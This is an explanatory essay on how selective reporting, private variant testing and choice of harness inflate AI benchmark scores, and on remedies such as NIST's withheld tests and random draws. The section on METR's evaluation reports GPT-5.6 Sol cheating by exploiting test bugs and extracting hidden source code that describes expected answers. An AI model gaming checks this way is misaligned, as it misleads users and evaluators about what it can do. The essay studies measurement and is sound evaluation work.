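Variants usually aren't identical, so Singh and colleagues also simulated a developer whose variants differ in quality. They reported that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. The paper's summary of the same results instead gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants. The 50-point figure is the better one to use because it appears both where the paper presents the simulation and in the appendix that explains it. The 100-point figure is probably left over from an earlier version. The abstract for the researchers' later NeurIPS presentation gives neither figure.

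Both figures depend mostly on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would differ. If the scores are normally distributed, gaining 50 points by picking the best of 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points. Gaining 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of 65.

The researchers also tried private testing on the Arena itself, using models from Cohere. In one trial, they submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. In the other, they submitted two versions of a larger model, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

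| Pair | Higher score | Lower score | Models ranked between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 1069 (±21) | 1052 (±22) | 4 |
| Different versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 1097 (±27) | 1059 (±21) | 9 |

(The reported intervals are slightly lopsided, so these margins are averages of the two sides.)

If these are 95% intervals, the 17-point gap between the identical copies has a standard error of about 15 points. Noise alone would produce an average gap of about 12 points, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. It still shows that a developer could gain several places by submitting the same model twice and keeping the better score.

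The 38-point gap between the two versions has a standard error of about 17, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 72 points. This is some evidence of a real difference. But one pair of models can't show how much a typical developer's variants differ, and the researchers picked these two versions in the hope of finding a difference.

### LMArena's reply

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes LMArena's first answer in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*: "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly." He found this disappointing because it didn't address how developers select the model they release. If a developer tests dozens of variants and releases the one with the highest score, the score LMArena publishes is still the highest of dozens.

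The rule would prevent a developer from advertising one model with another's score if LMArena enforced it, but it evidently failed to do so with Maverick. In April, LMArena said this happened because Meta had interpreted the policy differently than LMArena intended.

LMArena later answered more fully in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It put the gain from noise at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, and argued that even this disappears as new users vote on the released model. It said any larger gain must come from real improvements, which it considers good because a benchmark should help developers find their best model.

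LMArena also objected to the simulation in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*. An early version drew scores directly from a normal distribution without simulating any votes, and the arbitrary choice of variance determined the result. The paper now describes a simulation that generates votes and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them. This addresses part of the objection, but the researchers still have to assume how much the variants differ.

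LMArena pointed out that the intervals for the two identical copies in the live trials overlap, so there is no evidence that the copies differ. That is true, but the researchers already knew the copies were identical. They ran the trial to show how much a developer can gain from noise, and a developer can publish the higher score even when the intervals overlap.

LMArena also rejected several other claims in the paper:

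- The paper accused it of secretly favouring a few large companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system could handle. Large companies submit more because they build more, and it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.
- The paper said that open-source models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9%, including those such as Llama whose weights are public. Singh and colleagues put such models in a separate category, so this is partly a disagreement about definitions.
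- The paper reported that training on Arena data could improve performance by 112%. LMArena objected that this result came from a fixed set of 500 prompts marked by a language model, and not from the Arena's own voters.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers worked on models ranked on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

### How much of the gain is real

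The two sides agree fairly closely about how much noise alone raises the best variant's score. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, LMArena's simulation gives a gain of about 11 points, the exact calculation for normally distributed scores gives 14, and Singh and colleagues' approximation gives 18. They disagree mostly about variants that really differ.

We can separate the two sources with a model that Singh and colleagues use in their appendix. A variant's score is the developer's average, plus a real difference in quality with standard deviation σ, plus noise from the votes. Suppose there are 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, so that the noise has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The best score will be higher than the developer's average by about

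$$2.0\times\sqrt{\sigma^2+6.3^2}$$

points. If both parts are normally distributed, the real share of this gain is σ²/(σ² + 6.3²), which gives:

| Real spread between variants (σ) | Gain from publishing the best of 27 | Part that is real | Part that is noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 5 points | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 points | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

If the variants' real scores have a spread of 20 points, the published score is 42 points above the developer's average but overstates the chosen variant's real score by only 4. When the real differences are larger, the highest score more often belongs to a good variant, and luck matters less. So LMArena is right that a large gain has to be mostly real, if the developer releases the variant it tested.

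Even so, four models on the leaderboard fall within a 17-point range, so a 13-point gain from noise could move a developer up several places without any improvement in its model.

If LMArena keeps counting the votes from testing, new votes reduce this error only gradually. Suppose the chosen variant has 3,000 votes from testing and scores 13 points too high by luck. After 3,000 new votes, which aren't affected by the selection, the combined score is still about 6 points too high. After 27,000 new votes, the error is down to about 1 point. If LMArena discarded the votes from testing, the new score would be free of this error from the start, but imprecise at first.

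More votes would not have corrected the misleading impression of Maverick, because they would only have measured the popularity of the experimental version more precisely, and people could download a different version. Even if the experimental version was the luckiest of 27 versions with 3,000 votes each, noise would account for only about 13 of its 1,417 points.

### Better at what

A real gain on the Arena means that users prefer a model's answers more often. Willison notes that these users tend to favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length, which may have little to do with how good the model is otherwise. If a developer uses their votes to pick the best of 27 variants, some of the real gain could come from preferences like these.

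The 112% figure comes from an experiment in which Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model with different amounts of Arena data. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B on the 500 prompts, which LMArena had selected from users' questions. They also tested the models on MMLU, so the results give some idea of how specific such gains can be.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU score |
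|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while the MMLU scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. LMArena's objection is fair, because no human voted in this experiment and it doesn't show how much the training would raise a score on the live leaderboard. The experiment also tested training on Arena data rather than choosing among finished variants. But it does show that a model can improve greatly on Arena-style prompts without improving on a broader test of knowledge.

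Private testing may also help developers get such data. A company that runs its own model for the Arena receives the prompts users send to that model, so testing more variants brings in more prompts. In Cohere's records, about 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

Best-of-N selection also changes what the leaderboard shows about developers. Suppose developer A's variants are on average 20 points worse than developer B's. A tests 27 variants with a real spread of 20 points and releases the best, while B submits one typical model. A's published score will be about 22 points higher than B's, and its released model will actually be about 18 points better with Arena voters. The ranking correctly shows which of the two released models those voters prefer, but a reader who concludes from it that A generally builds better models is wrong.

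B might have done better than A with the same number of tests, so it matters whether every developer knew that it could test many variants. LMArena says they were all allowed to, but it also promised to state this explicitly in a future version of its policy, which suggests that the existing version wasn't clear. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories.

Willison proposes a footnote for the model in first place, giving the number of variants its developer tested and the scores of the unreleased ones. The number alone would let a reader estimate the largest error that luck could plausibly cause. The scores would show how much the variants differed, which the two sides disagree about.

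### The Arena's rules

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to ban developers from withdrawing scores after private testing, to set a public limit on the number of variants, and to publish how many each developer had tested.

In its reply, LMArena proposed a more limited change. It had previously added a model to the leaderboard once the model had 2,000 votes, including votes from private testing. Now, if a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model received another 2,000 votes after its release. LMArena also planned to mark clearly which models it had retired.

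The label would help, but the score could still be too high when LMArena removes the label. If 27 identical variants get 2,000 votes each, the best one scores about 16 points too high. Another 2,000 votes for that variant reduce the error to about 8 points if LMArena combines them with the first 2,000. A developer that tested exactly ten variants would get no label, even though its best score could be about 12 points too high.

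The organisation now calls itself Arena, and its website still carries the reply as *Our response*. The reply describes these changes as preliminary plans, so it doesn't establish which rules apply today. The plans would still let developers test several variants before a release, and none of the listed changes would require them to publish the scores of variants they withdraw.

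## One benchmark, several set-ups

A developer testing one model on one benchmark still has to choose a set-up, and different set-ups can give different scores. If the developer tries several and reports only the highest score, it is selecting which result to show, as it would be if it ran several benchmarks and reported only the best result. Readers can easily miss this because the benchmark has the same name in every set-up.

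### How much the set-up matters

Epoch AI describes many of these choices in a post on why benchmarking is hard. It starts with GPQA Diamond, one of the simplest benchmarks to run, since the evaluator only has to give the model a question, four possible answers and an instruction to choose one. Yet the four software libraries that Epoch compared each word the prompt differently. They also use three different default settings for *temperature*, which controls how random a model's answers are.

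Epoch ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures. Its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap that would be a respectable lead over a rival. The benchmark has only 198 questions, so a single run that scores 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, and the differences weren't statistically significant. Epoch saw variation of this size even with the same implementation, so a developer that published the 80% would mostly be publishing a lucky result.

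The set-up matters much more when a model works as an *agent*, using software tools over many steps. The program that runs the agent, often called a *scaffold*, determines which tools it has and how it receives instructions. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the open model Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15. A score near 70% on the benchmark's 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

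Sometimes part of a benchmark doesn't run. OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because of difficulties with its computing infrastructure. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477, or 70%. Its score on all 500 would be 66.8% if it failed the other 23 and 71.4% if it solved them all. Leaving problems out for a technical reason is less worrying than leaving them out because the model did badly on them, but the missing problems could still be harder than average.

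The score can also depend on how the evaluator accesses the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported that scores on tau-bench, a test with simulated customers, differed by 23 points between its own programming interface and a standard one. When Epoch ran open models through various hosting companies, some cut answers short or returned nothing. Epoch counted these failures as wrong answers in this experiment, though it normally fixes such errors before reporting a score.

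Faults like these mostly lower scores, which can lead to subtle selection. A developer will naturally look for a fault when its model scores lower than expected, but has less reason to look when it scores higher. Even if every correction were justified, the published scores would still be too high on average, because scores that were too high by luck were not rechecked.

### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a model called o3 and reported a score slightly above 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models such as GPT-4 scored below 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. Epoch, which developed the benchmark, tested the released model independently and found that it scored about 10%. Epoch published its results on 18 April, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

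The model was one of several things that had changed between the two tests. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, explained that the company had optimised the released version for cost, speed and general usefulness. A second benchmark supports this explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes reasoning tests, also found the released o3 significantly worse than the December preview.

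The set-up may have changed too. In a statement that BusinessGhana quotes, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal scaffold or given the model more computing time for each problem. Either could raise the score of an otherwise identical model, but the two published scores don't show by how much.

Epoch also thought OpenAI might have used an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch's own test used 290. A score of 25% on the earlier set is 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 problems, the December system would have scored 15.5% on it even if it had failed all 110 additional problems, which is still above the later score of 10%. So the change of problems probably explains at most part of the drop, and the rest has to come from the model, the set-up or chance.

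Dividing the remainder between these causes requires a test that changes one at a time. For example, if OpenAI had made the December model available, Epoch could have run it in its own set-up, and the difference between that score and the released model's would have measured the effect of the version alone.

OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score that matched what Epoch later found. But the 25% score got the attention, and someone who expected that performance from the released model would have been disappointed. Meta caused the same problem for Llama 4 users by using an unreleased chat model on Chatbot Arena.

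OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath, and Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) notes that the company has exclusive access to some of the problems. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know this, and that it should have been more open with them. A developer that can see the problems could tune its set-up to them, though access alone isn't evidence that OpenAI did.

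The argument over 10% and 25% is now mainly of historical interest. Epoch later added a harder set, Tier 4. OpenAI reports that on the second version of Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 87.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 83.0%. FrontierMath therefore has little room left to show improvement in the best models.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The o3 comparison changed too many things at once to show what the set-up contributed. A September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra showed this much more clearly. It used ARC-AGI-3, a collection of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends partly on how many moves it needs compared with people.

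ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The *Standard harness* gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. It provides all the information needed to solve the game, but the model has to write down any of its thinking that it will need later. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses the developer's features for managing long tasks. For Astra, these preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long sessions (*compaction*), so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

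ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

People usually quote the best score in each column, 62.7% and 99.9%, but these come from different effort levels. In the full table, which has scores for both harnesses at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter adds 36 points at max effort and 45 at high effort. Its best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run on the Standard harness.

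The table also separates the effect of the harness from the effect of choosing the best run. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the highest of six scores could be partly luck. But the six scores with the Provider Adapter average 98.3%, so choosing the best adds only 1.6 points. Almost all of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore comes from the difference between set-ups.

### Why two settings made such a difference

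OpenAI had explained the likely reason in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the official test. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports, based on records of the games, that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part, so Sol could no longer see its early moves.

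OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the reasoning between moves and replacing the deletion with compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that this is the fairer test because it trains its models to work this way and uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize kept the harness plain because it wanted to measure the model's general intelligence without the human intelligence that goes into building a system for a particular task. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game it had a hand-crafted harness for, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

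That is a good argument against harnesses built for particular games, but it applies less well to OpenAI's two settings, which are general features that customers can use for any long task. People who play the games can also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. If the aim is to compare models with people, a harness that preserves a model's reasoning is arguably closer to the conditions people play under.

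The Standard harness is still useful, because a buyer may want to know how models compare when nobody has adapted the interface to them. But the same interface may not suit them all equally. This harness may lower the score of a model trained to rely on hidden reasoning more than the score of one that writes thorough notes.

### Which claim the 99.9% supports

OpenAI claims in its launch post that Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, meaning it has practically reached the top score. The result with the Provider Adapter harness supports this. With that harness at max effort, Astra also used fewer moves than the median human on 96.0% of levels.

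ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve them with the Standard harness, where Astra's best score was 62.7%.

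OpenAI's table puts Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both measured with the Standard harness. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra used its own harness with two settings changed, but a reader who compares the three numbers will attribute the whole gap to the models.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison with Sol is 62.7% against 7.8%, and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage used the wrong comparison. We can also estimate the lead with OpenAI's preferred settings, but Sol's score then comes from the public games and Astra's from games that ARC Prize keeps private.

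| Comparison | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different harnesses, as in OpenAI's table | 99.9% | 7.8% | 92 points |
| Both on the Standard harness | 62.7% | 7.8% | 55 points |
| Both with retained reasoning and compaction (different games) | 99.9% | 38.3% | 62 points |

Astra is much better than Sol in all three comparisons, so the mismatch exaggerates a real improvement. The mismatch matters more for the comparison with Opus 5. Astra leads Opus 5 by 32 points on the Standard harness, but The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. Nvidia's harness may have needed much more adaptation to the games than OpenAI's two settings did, but the result shows that Opus 5 could score higher than 30.2%.

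### Scores revised around the launch

The choice of set-up affected other results besides ARC-AGI-3. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared an early draft and archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that several scores had changed. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in the draft sent to journalists before the launch and 99.9% in the published version. These match ARC Prize's Provider Adapter scores at max and high effort respectively, so OpenAI may simply have replaced the max-effort result with the best of the six.

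Some figures changed and later returned to their earlier values. Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, and OpenAI's table later showed 87.8% again. Tier 4 started with only 50 problems, so a ten-point difference is about five problems.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the scaffold and the run, and that it made the changes to give its best estimates. Not all of the changes favoured Astra, since two Claude models' scores on a healthcare benchmark went up. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, said that late changes are common because developers are often still adjusting the model and set-up in the last days before a launch.

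Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University were more suspicious. They described "benchmaxxing", the industry's term for rerunning tests under different conditions to get higher scores. They also complained that OpenAI's technical report on Astra doesn't give the number of items in the internal test of false statements, so readers can't calculate how much of the change from 4.2% to 2% could be noise.

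The revisions show that OpenAI had more than one defensible score for the same model and benchmark, and that readers normally see only the one it settles on. They don't prove that OpenAI picked its set-ups for their results. Chen suggests that companies should explain what changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 5.5% on a test of exploiting recent flaws in the Chrome browser. OpenAI explains in a footnote that the score is low because of a 300-turn limit, and that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. A reader who knows both figures can decide whether the turn limit matters to her.

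### Three estimates from the same evaluation

How an evaluator marks the attempts is also part of the set-up, and it can change a result even if nobody reruns the model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks at a 50% success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the hours in a time horizon are a human's working time on the task, not how long the model can keep running.

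Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating if a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
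|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

To see why the estimates differ so much, suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves 30 properly, fails 30 and cheats successfully on 40. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 70% if it counts as success. If we exclude the attempts where it cheated, the rate is 30 out of 60, or 50%. The tasks are therefore longer than the model's 50% time horizon if cheating counts as failure, but well within it if cheating counts as success.

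This change in the success rate can produce a much larger change in hours. If success falls by about nine points each time task length doubles, a 40-point difference corresponds to between four and five doublings. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings.

Each rule measures something different. Someone who wants Sol to solve a task properly should count cheating as failure, since a program that only appears to work is no use to her. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can pass the test by any means, which might interest someone studying how easily it can fool an automatic check.

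Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated treats them as missing data. This gives a fair estimate of honest ability only if, among tasks of the same length, the model was equally likely to cheat on those it could have solved and those it couldn't. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, leaving those attempts out makes it look too capable. Counting them all as failures can make it look less capable than it is, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. So if the model does cheat mostly when stuck, its honest time horizon would lie somewhere between these two estimates, apart from sampling error.

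METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The highest is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval for the 71-hour estimate is so wide. Even the standard estimate depends on METR detecting the cheating. METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

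METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

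### When the reader has every score

The three cases differ in how much a reader can learn from the disagreement between scores. With o3, the model, the problems and probably the computing budget changed together, so nobody can attribute the drop to any one of them. ARC Prize kept the same model and benchmark and changed the harness. METR used the same attempts and changed only how it treated cheating, which therefore explains the entire difference between its estimates.

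When an evaluator publishes the scores from every set-up, readers can choose the one that fits the claim they want to check. A programmer who plans to use Astra with its developer's context management can use the Provider Adapter score. If she wants to compare Astra with Opus 5 through the same basic interface, she needs both models' Standard scores.

A reader who sees only the highest score learns what the model achieved in one set-up, but not how much the result depended on that set-up. If OpenAI and ARC Prize had published only the 99.9% score, she could correctly conclude that Astra can solve almost all of these games. But she couldn't tell from the score or its standard error that the result could fall by more than a third with another harness.

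The usual correction for picking the best result doesn't help her much either. It removes the part of a high score due to luck. Luck was probably most of the difference on GPQA Diamond, but it played a small part on ARC-AGI-3, where the best set-up really was better. Reducing Astra's 99.9% towards the average of the twelve runs would give about 71%, which isn't a good estimate of its performance with either harness.

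### The case for best effort

Evaluators who want to know what a model can do have a strong case for looking for the best set-up. If they use a poor one, they may mistake its faults for limits of the model. Anyone who took GPT-5.6 Sol's first score on the public games as the limit of its ability would have made this mistake.

As with prompts, a model only has to succeed reliably in one set-up to show that it has an ability. This matters especially for dangerous abilities, because a determined attacker could build a better harness than the one in a basic safety evaluation.

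Epoch accepts both kinds of test for agents. It thinks a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but that measuring the limits of current AI requires leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It also warns that adapting the harness to each model makes models harder to compare and risks tuning the harness to the test. Testing the chosen harness on new tasks reduces that risk, as it does for a chosen prompt.

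A best-effort score is most useful to a buyer if she can get the same set-up. Buyers of o3 could not, because they received a different version of the model, but OpenAI's settings for Astra are available to anyone who uses its programming interface. A score from a harness that only the developer has, or that costs far more than a customer would pay, may still show what the model can do, but it is a poor guide to the product she would buy.

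Both models in a comparison also need a best-effort set-up. A developer knows its own model well and has a strong incentive to find the settings that suit it, but it may take a rival's score from a public leaderboard. Even if it reports both scores accurately, part of its lead could come from the extra work it put into its own set-up. The same care in setting up Opus 5 for ARC-AGI-3 might have removed most of Astra's 70-point lead in OpenAI's table.

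## Tests whose selection is taken out of the developer's hands

So far, readers have had to work out afterwards how a developer's choices affected a score. They wouldn't need to if those choices were made without the developer, before any results existed. A public body can set the test, or the test can be drawn at random from a published list.

### NIST's withheld tests

On 27 July 2026 NIST (2026) announced a programme of this kind, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). *Data providers* give NIST a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it. *Model providers* submit models, and NIST tests them all on the same data and scores them the same way. Because NIST withholds the data, developers can't train on it.

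The programme started with three tests, all using images. In August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one system, "Example Model 1".

| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | Say whether an image shows one dot, two or none | 641 | Mean squared error 0.27 (0.24 to 0.30) |
| Genome variants | Check whether a set of genetic variants was identified correctly | 10,000 | Average error rate 56.1% (54.9% to 57.2%) |
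| Public safety | Say whether three video frames show an emergency | 3,000 | Detection cost 0.069 (0.031 to 0.104) |

A developer might have preferred to leave out the genome result, because the example model did worse than a model that gave the same answer every time. Such a model would score 50%, since the score averages two error rates, for wrongly saying yes and wrongly saying no.

NIST also fixes the prompt and the scoring rule. In the public safety test, according to NIST's *Public Safety Visual Event Recognition* (2026), the score is

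$$P(\text{miss})+1980\times P(\text{false alarm})$$

The large weight comes from assuming that emergencies are rare and that a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss. Lower scores are better, and a model that never raises an alarm scores 1. Suppose model A misses 5% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of ordinary scenes, while model B misses 60% and never raises a false alarm. B wins with a score of 0.60 to A's 2.03. If misses and false alarms counted equally, A would win easily. A developer that could set the weight after seeing the results could make either model come first.

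### Can a developer withdraw a result?

NIST's *AITE Overview* says that NIST will post results for all submitted systems and name the organisations that submitted them. This seems to rule out withdrawing a bad score, but NIST's published descriptions of the programme contain no explicit rule on withdrawal. The agreement that participants must sign may contain one. The road map from NIST (2026) promises results only for each "eligible" model and doesn't define the word.

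If NIST does post every result, a developer gains much less from submitting many versions of a model. The results table lists the date of each submission, so a reader could count a company's entries and adjust its best score for the luck that comes with more tries. Chatbot Arena's readers couldn't do this with Meta's private variants.

Developers still decide whether to take part. A company that expects a poor result can stay away, or test its model on similar data first and enter only if it does well. Because the programme is voluntary and new, a company's absence is hardly suspicious yet.

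NIST doesn't choose the tests at random either. In the early phases, it will select data providers partly by how easily it can add their tests and how useful they are likely to be. This choice doesn't depend on any model's results, so it doesn't favour a particular developer. But three image tests are a small sample of what AI systems do, and NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

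### What the AI 800-2 draft recommends

Most evaluations will still take place outside NIST. In January 2026, the agency published draft voluntary guidance for them, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments until 31 March, and no final version seems to have appeared.

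Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the reporting practices in some detail. Evaluators should:

- state the uncertainty of a score, including what comes from the model's inconsistency and what comes from the choice of items
- acknowledge that the margin of error may not cover changes in prompt format or test conditions
- document the settings of the test, and consider publishing results for each item as well as the average
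- qualify their claims to fit the evidence.

The draft also describes publishing transcripts of the model's work as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers want evaluators to run each task several times. If a model scores 70% on a single run, it may always fail the same 30% of tasks or fail a different 30% each time. A company could keep the first kind of model away from the tasks it can't do, but couldn't predict when the second kind would fail.

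The practices that the Princeton comment describes would have supplied much of the information missing from launch tables. But like the STREAM checklist, they don't include listing the benchmarks that a developer ran and didn't report.

### A random draw, step by step

An evaluator who can't afford to run a whole suite could let chance choose part of it. For the choice to be ignorable, she has to prevent the developer from influencing it at any stage:

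1. **Publish the suite.** The evaluator lists every benchmark, with its version, set-up and scoring rule, and says how many she will draw. After this, nobody can drop a benchmark, change the harness or pick a more flattering metric because of the results.
2. **Freeze the model.** The developer gives her the exact version that customers will get, or publishes a digital fingerprint of its weights that she can check later. This prevents the developer from using a different version for each benchmark. It also has to happen before the draw, because otherwise the developer could tune the model for the benchmarks that come up.
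3. **Draw with public randomness.** She announces that a published program will make the draw, using a random number that an outside service will release at a stated time. NIST has run a service of this kind, called a randomness beacon, since 2013. Neither she nor the developer can then choose the outcome.
4. **Run the drawn benchmarks.** She runs them herself or has another independent body do it. A rule set in advance says what happens if a run crashes or the model cheats, so nobody can repeat a run just because the score was low.
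5. **Publish every drawn result.** She does this by a fixed date, including for runs that failed.

The draw needs public randomness because a private random number gives almost no protection. There are 658,008 ways to draw five benchmarks from 40. A developer that could choose the seed could try millions of seeds and keep one that selected the five benchmarks on which its model scored best. The draw would still look random to anyone who later checked the program.

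The procedure doesn't stop a developer from testing 50 variants in private and submitting the best one. But the evaluator runs the submitted variant again, so lucky answers in the earlier runs don't count toward the published score. If she also uses items that the developer has never seen, choosing the best variant doesn't bias the published score upward.

### What a redraw does

In the earlier suite of five benchmarks, with true scores of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 30, a single random draw averages 66. If the developer may ask for one redraw from the remaining four benchmarks and publish the better of the two scores, the published score averages 80. This is because four of the ten possible pairs include the 90, and the 30 is never the higher score in a pair.

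Letting the developer withhold scores is just as harmful. If the developer must accept the draw but may withhold any score below the mean, readers see only 70, 80 or 90, which also average 80. Two draws in five produce no published result.

Announcing the draw in advance reduces this problem even if nobody can force the developer to publish. Readers then know that the test took place and which benchmark it used, so they have good reason to assume that a missing result is bad. This only works if the evaluator announces every draw, because a developer that can arrange several draws in secret and announce one afterwards can still choose its best result.

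### Checking a developer's claims

A random draw can also be used to check scores a developer already published. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004), the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein study a speaker who wants a listener to accept a request. Whether the listener should accept depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one.

Suppose a buyer wants a model that is good at both coding and mathematics but has time to test only one of the two skills. Some models are good at both, some only at coding and some only at mathematics, but every developer claims its model is good at both. The table shows how often each kind of model passes.

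| Who chooses the test | Good at both | Only coding | Only mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The buyer, always coding | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| A coin, after the claim | 100% | 50% | 50% |

If the developer chooses, the test is useless. Always testing coding and tossing a coin produce the same total error here, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better. If a model good at both is accepted after a coding test with probability *p* and after a mathematics test with probability *q*, it is wrongly rejected with probability 1 − *p* − *q*. A model good only at coding can make the same claims and be wrongly accepted with probability at least *p*, and one good only at mathematics with probability at least *q*. The three error probabilities therefore add up to at least 1.

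They call this constraint the *L-principle* and use it to find the best rule in more complicated cases, some of which require a random check. Their model treats the speaker's qualities as fixed, but AI developers can adapt to how they are tested, which strengthens the case for choosing the test at random. If buyers always test coding, a developer can neglect mathematics and still pass every time.

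The same idea works for a table of scores. If a developer publishes scores on 40 benchmarks and has inflated ten of them, an evaluator who reruns five at random has a 78% chance of including at least one inflated score. If the developer has inflated only two, the chance is 24%. The evaluator must also distinguish inflation from noise and from honest differences in set-up, so small exaggerations will often go undetected.

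### Drawing a few or running everything

Running the whole suite is better if the evaluator has the resources, because no draw is needed and every benchmark gets a score.

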